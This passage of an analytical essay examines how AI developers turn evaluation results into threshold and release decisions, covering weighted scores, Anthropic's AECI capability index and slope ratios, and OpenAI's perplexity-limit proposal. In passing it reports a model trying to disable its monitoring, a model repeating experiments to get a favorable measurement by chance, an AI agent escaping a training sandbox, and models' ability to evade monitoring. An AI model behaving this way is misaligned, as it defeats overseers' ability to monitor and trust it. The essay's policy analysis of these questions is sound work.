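Explicit weights can also make a decision look more precise than it is. In the five-criterion example, test error alone could move the composite by a couple of points, so a score of 65.4 is weak evidence that a model should pass a threshold of 65. Staff who know the weights also have a reason to train the model for the tests that count most. Meta keeps some of its risk tests from the teams that train its models to reduce overfitting, and doing the same would help protect a weighted score.

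Reviewers using judgment can consider things that no score captures. If a model does badly on a biology test because its software tools kept crashing, a reviewer can ignore the reassuringly low score, while a fixed formula would count it in full. OpenAI cites information about the robustness of the test methods as an example of what its reviewers consider. One record of a model trying to disable its monitoring might also deserve more attention than hundreds of ordinary test results.

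But reviewers can just as easily discount a sound result that they don't like. Outsiders can't distinguish the two cases, because in both the company reports that it considered all the evidence. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a related criticism, that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability and that its new governance section is thin.

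At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated person makes the final decision, appoints the advisory group and can act without it, although the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, two people decide. In the experiments on weights, individuals varied much more than panel averages did, so leaving the final step to one or two people probably makes close decisions less predictable. An advisory panel helps only if its view influences their decision.

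A developer could combine approaches by publishing a weighted score for each model and letting its leaders overrule it with a written reason. After ten or twenty releases, outsiders would know how often leaders had overruled the score and in which direction. If nearly every exception allowed a release that the score would have blocked, the developer would need to explain why.

### What would let outsiders test a judgment

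A developer could begin by publishing, for each risk area, the tests it used, the cut-offs it set beforehand, and any cut-offs it changed afterwards. It would also need to say what it does when the tests disagree. Where exact results are too sensitive to publish, it could report only which side of each cut-off the model was on.

A developer could then publish what would have reversed its decision. OpenAI already commits to documenting the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk might no longer hold. To be useful, these conditions would need to be specific. For example, OpenAI could state that it would withdraw the model if attackers got past its safeguards more than 10 percent of the time, which would be equivalent to reporting a decision margin.

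Advisers could also repeat the judgment with one piece of evidence missing. If they would still approve the model without the monitoring results but not without the refusal tests, the decision depends mainly on the refusal tests. Each adviser should answer before any discussion. A second group that hasn't seen the first decision would be better, since people who have just approved a model may want to appear consistent.

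Past decisions contain information about weights too, if the developer publishes comparable scores. In this invented record, only biology and safeguards matter:

| Model | Biology | Safeguards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 90 | Release |
| B | 55 | 80 | Hold |
| C | 60 | 65 | Release |
| D | 50 | 80 | Hold |

Let b be the weight on biology, with the rest on safeguards. If the developer used a weighted average and one threshold, A must have a higher composite than B:

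90 − 45b > 80 − 25b, so b < 0.5.

C must also have a higher composite than D:

65 − 5b > 80 − 30b, so b > 0.6.

No weight satisfies both conditions, and an outsider can find this out without knowing the threshold. The developer may have changed its priorities, used evidence outside the two scores, or followed a rule that isn't an average. Any of these could be legitimate, but the outsider could now ask the developer which one explains the decisions.

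Real records will be harder to use because the rules keep changing. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, one of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. *The Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's page on its policy, lists four versions in under two years. Anthropic's full risk reports are also hard to match to individual releases, because they appear every three to six months and cover all its public models together.

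Hypothetical cases would avoid this problem, because the answers would not reveal a real model's abilities. The developer could describe twenty imaginary models, with different capabilities, safeguards and release plans, and publish which ones it would approve. When the framework changed, the developer could decide the same cases again, and any that went from "hold" to "release" would show what the change meant in practice.

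Outside reviewers could examine the confidential evidence that some of this work needs. Anthropic has committed to an external review of a risk report if it covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed and publish their disagreements. Anthropic could also ask them to reach their own release decision before reading the company's conclusion, and to say what evidence would change their minds.

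## A composite capability index in a threshold decision

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a rare documented case of a composite informing a framework decision. Under version 3.1 of the company's policy, a model could cross the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by automating research in a way that dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. To judge the second criterion, Anthropic needs a measure of general progress that lasts longer than any one benchmark. It introduced one in April 2026, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

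When a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic has to treat automated research as a live risk from the model. Crossing it can also trigger further duties, such as external review of a risk report, but it doesn't block a release. The decision therefore comes a step before a release decision, though it raises the same problem of comparing a composite with a threshold.

### How the index weights benchmarks

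Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks using a method by Ho and colleagues. A higher score means that a model is more capable, not that it is safer.

The method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. In the index, models take the place of students and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. In the usual form of the theory,

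expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap to put them on one scale.

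The index has no stated weights, but some benchmarks still influence it more than others. In this invented example, the analyst has already estimated the difficulty and discrimination of two benchmarks, and picks the ability that minimises the sum of squared differences between a model's actual and expected scores.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 140 | 150 |
| Discrimination | 0.05 | 0.10 |
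| Expected score of a model with ability 150 | 62% | 50% |
| Effect of one more point on that model's index | +0.15 | +0.33 |
| Expected score of a model with ability 190 | 92% | 98% |
| Effect of one more point on that model's index | +2.5 | +1.1 |

A point on B counts about twice as much as a point on A for the weaker model, but only about half as much for the stronger one, because nearly every strong model does well on B and the benchmark no longer separates them. The weights in this index therefore depend on the model's level, whereas a weighted average uses the same weights for every model.

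One extra point on A also moves the stronger model's index about 16 times as far as the weaker model's, so small testing errors matter much more near the top. For example, Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score more uncertain.

Judgments about weights enter through the choice of benchmarks. The method treats each benchmark as separate evidence about a single ability, so a developer that adds five similar coding tests will pull the index towards coding skill. MMLU-Pro caused the same double counting on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but here readers can't see it in a list of weights.

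### A ratio between 1.86 and 4.3

Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks link the two sets of data, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Outsiders can apply the method to public scores but can't check Anthropic's numbers.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plotted the scores of its own models by date, keeping only those that set a new high. It then fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen breakpoint model and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as before. Using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint gave ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

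The policy's example of dramatic acceleration is a doubling, so the choice of breakpoint can put the result on either side of the line. Figures that Anthropic published later, in its card for Claude Opus 4.7, help to show why. The earlier trend was 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Suppose that the breakpoint model was exactly on the old trend and that the later line runs straight from it to Mythos Preview. Then

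slope ratio = 1 + (points above the old trend) / (old slope × years since the breakpoint).

The ratio is 3.6 with a breakpoint two months before Mythos Preview and about 1.9 with one six months before. It is exactly 2 with a breakpoint a little over five months before. This simplified version nearly reproduces Anthropic's range using the score of a single new model, so the range reflects the choice of breakpoint more than the size of the jump, which was worth about five months of normal progress in every case.

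An error in the score also changes the ratio more when the window is short. With the two-month breakpoint, the ratio would change from 3.6 to 4.9 if the score were 3 points too high, or to 2.2 if it were 3 points too low.

Anthropic checked how uncertain the scores were by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. This probably understates how much people could disagree about what the index should measure. Suppose 60 of 200 benchmarks test coding. A random 160 of the 200 will nearly always include between 43 and 53 coding tests, so coding stays at roughly 30 percent of the benchmarks. The refits therefore wouldn't show what the scores would be if coding counted for half of the index, or a tenth.

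Removing whole families of benchmarks is a better test. Anthropic also did this and found the slope ratio relatively stable, but it gave no figures. It still named the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could emphasise or play down Mythos Preview's strengths. It used the benchmarks it already tracked internally, and acknowledged that this also has a selection effect.

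### Doubling depends on the scale

Saying that progress has doubled also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. The index can rank models sensibly even if this isn't true.

The acceleration measured in METR's time horizon depends on the scale used. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* took logarithms of the time horizon to make its growth roughly linear before looking for acceleration. Suppose a model's time horizon grows from 1 hour to 4 hours in one year and from 4 hours to 16 in the next. In hours, the gain is 3 in the first year and 12 in the second, a slope ratio of 4. In logarithms, the same test results give equal gains, so the ratio is 1.

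The AECI has its own logarithmic scale, because each extra point of ability multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. This convention is reasonable, but there is no reason to think the scale tracks the pace of research.

The choice of measure and baseline also matters. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the public index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it covers as over the two before, with a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024. On METR's time horizon, the acceleration was 40 percent and came in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. The pace therefore nearly doubled at a time when nobody would have attributed the change to automated research. A later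 developer will also get a different slope ratio depending on whether its baseline starts before or after 2024.

### Why Anthropic decided that the threshold had not been crossed

Anthropic designed the index to rule out AI-driven acceleration. It reasoned that if progress in general capabilities isn't speeding up, AI can't be speeding it up. If it is, staff have to find out why, because a company can also progress faster by hiring people, buying computers or having a good idea. The index showed a bend for Mythos Preview, so the decision depended on what had caused it.

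Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace:

- Staff interviews traced the gains to human research done without much help from the AI models of the time.
- The bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview will do for later models.
- Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as having no AI, which Anthropic thinks is far too little to double overall progress.
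- Early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own looked smaller once staff followed them up.

The first reason would settle the matter if outsiders could check it. Anthropic calls it its most direct evidence, but also the part it can least substantiate in public because the details are sensitive. Anthropic gave external reviewers more information than it made public.

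The second reason is sound, but it also counts against the measure. If the index can only detect acceleration after a new generation of models has arrived, a developer that waits for it will recognise a feedback loop late, whereas Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger in the loop's early stages.

The third reason contains something very like a weight. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one staff reported, or about 40 times instead of 4. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, then

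2 = 40^k, so k ≈ 0.19,

and a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. Someone who thought that k was 0.5 would get a factor of exactly 2 from the same survey and conclude that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic's argument for a low value is that promising ideas still need large amounts of computing power to test. That makes sense, but Anthropic didn't publish its estimate of k, and the exponent matters at least as much as any benchmark in the index.

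Three of the four reasons rest on staff reports, as does the main reason, which does not involve the index. Anthropic used Mythos Preview extensively in its own work and thought the model was not close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. It describes this as a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and on watching their work.

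Anthropic had few other options by then, because Mythos Preview and the models just before it had beaten the top human thresholds on the automated research tasks the company used to rely on. Those tasks could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic also published cases in which the model went wrong, to illustrate its limits. In one, a user caught four errors in a tutorial the model had written. In another, the model ran about 160 further experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a favorable measurement by chance. These cases show real weaknesses, but because Anthropic selected them, they don't show how often the weaknesses occur.

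A survey of 18 people also informed the decision. One thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time. Such discussions might clear up misunderstandings, but they could also bias the results if only the people who gave alarming answers have to explain themselves.

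Anthropic concluded that the threshold did not apply, though its confidence dropped moderately. The slope ratio affected how confident the company was and how much it had to explain, but it doesn't seem to have come close to deciding the outcome. A different set of benchmarks would probably have led to the same conclusion, though different people in charge might have reached another one.

In a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, one reader agreed that Anthropic had "a lot to clarify" about its speed-up estimates and suggested that outsiders draft the survey they would like developers to give their staff. The article *Over eight months of progress in two* focused more on the trend than on the threshold. It estimated that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months, though the figure in its title is over eight months, and asked whether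 this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster pace.

Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* offers a partial answer to the problem of causes. It describes combining the trend in capabilities with data on training compute to estimate how much improvement came from more computing power and how much from better software. A developer could publish this split without revealing its methods, but it would still have to show whether people or AI models had improved the software.

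### Later models on the same index

One new model can't show whether a trend has changed. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old trend, within the error bars. That is weak evidence against a faster pace, because Anthropic had little time to use Mythos Preview to develop Opus 4.7.

Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, since it scored lower than Mythos Preview and the calculation includes only models that set a new high. This rule makes sense for tracking the best model available, but it means that an exceptional model can raise the ratio without an ordinary one soon afterwards being able to lower it. If we treat the two models as released together, their average score is 3.4 points above the old trend. The ratio then falls from 3.6 to 2.5 with the two-month breakpoint, and from 1.9 to 1.5 with the six-month one.

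By December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had published charts of the company's models since 2023, including three unreleased ones from August, September and November. According to a Chinese trade report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Anthropic's researchers presumably had much better AI help with the November model than with Mythos Preview, so it is harder to credit the gain to people alone.

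### One measure in place of many

Kaplan published the charts in reply to a proposal to avoid composites altogether. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. He released OpenAI's figures as a first step. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

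A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave the right tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower values are better for both measures. Developers measure them after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text.

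Perplexity has advantages over an index of benchmarks because nobody has to pick weights or keep replacing tests that have become too easy. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

The main weakness of pretraining loss is that it ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's own models show how much this leaves out. The figures below are AECI scores from Kaplan's article, as reported by Lorica and by 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). The last two columns apply invented limits, one on loss and one on the index.

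| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Loss limit just above GPT-4.5's level | AECI limit of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 | Blocked | Allowed |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 | Allowed | Blocked |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 | Allowed | Blocked |

The two limits give opposite answers for three of the four models. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, which is over a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's pace before Mythos Preview, but their losses barely differ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's chart the same way over a longer period. GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years after GPT-4 but was barely ahead of it on pretraining, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. Pretraining has been improving again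 since GPT-5.3.

Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and he listed progress outside pretraining as a challenge himself. But if the other measurements can also block a model, developers still have to decide how to combine them.

Perplexity also has weights. The loss is an average over all the tokens in the test text, so each kind of text counts in proportion to its length. Suppose virology papers make up 1 percent of the text, and a new model's loss on them drops by 0.5, which cuts its perplexity on virology by 39 percent. That drop lowers the overall loss by only 0.005, because whoever assembled the text gave virology a weight of 0.01, probably without thinking of it as a weight.

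Mowshowitz also points out that perplexity is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this particular problem. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a reasonable third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for all the companies. That third party would then set the weights on virology and every other subject.

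### Gaming the limit

A developer can stay within a limit on perplexity by making the model's perplexity worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because a single token with a probability of zero makes the whole loss infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler versions, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once, could be hard to distinguish from honest research. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan raised the same objection and thought a developer could avoid the limit this way with almost no downside.

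Developers could also obey the limit and put their effort into reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan thinks this might increase the risk that models behave in ways their developers didn't intend, which would undermine the limit's purpose of improving safety. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies could save improvements they discover during a slowdown, then catch up very quickly once the limit loosened. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm as a baseline standard to which developers could add further limits. That seems right if the alternative is no limit at all. The argument is weaker as a case for perplexity over other measures, and they prefer some other ways of slowing down.

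The proposal also lacks most of what a threshold decision needs. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. They did say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity doesn't measure. Perplexity also had little to do with OpenAI's recent pause. The company says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September because an AI agent had escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

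Kaplan would keep perplexity and track three more things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover most of what perplexity leaves out. A developer could set a separate limit on each of the four measures, which would require no weights between them. If it instead let a good result on monitoring offset a high capability score, it would have to decide how much weight to give monitoring. Even with separate limits, the measure of overall capability would presumably be an index like the AECI, whose result depends on which benchmarks the developer includes.
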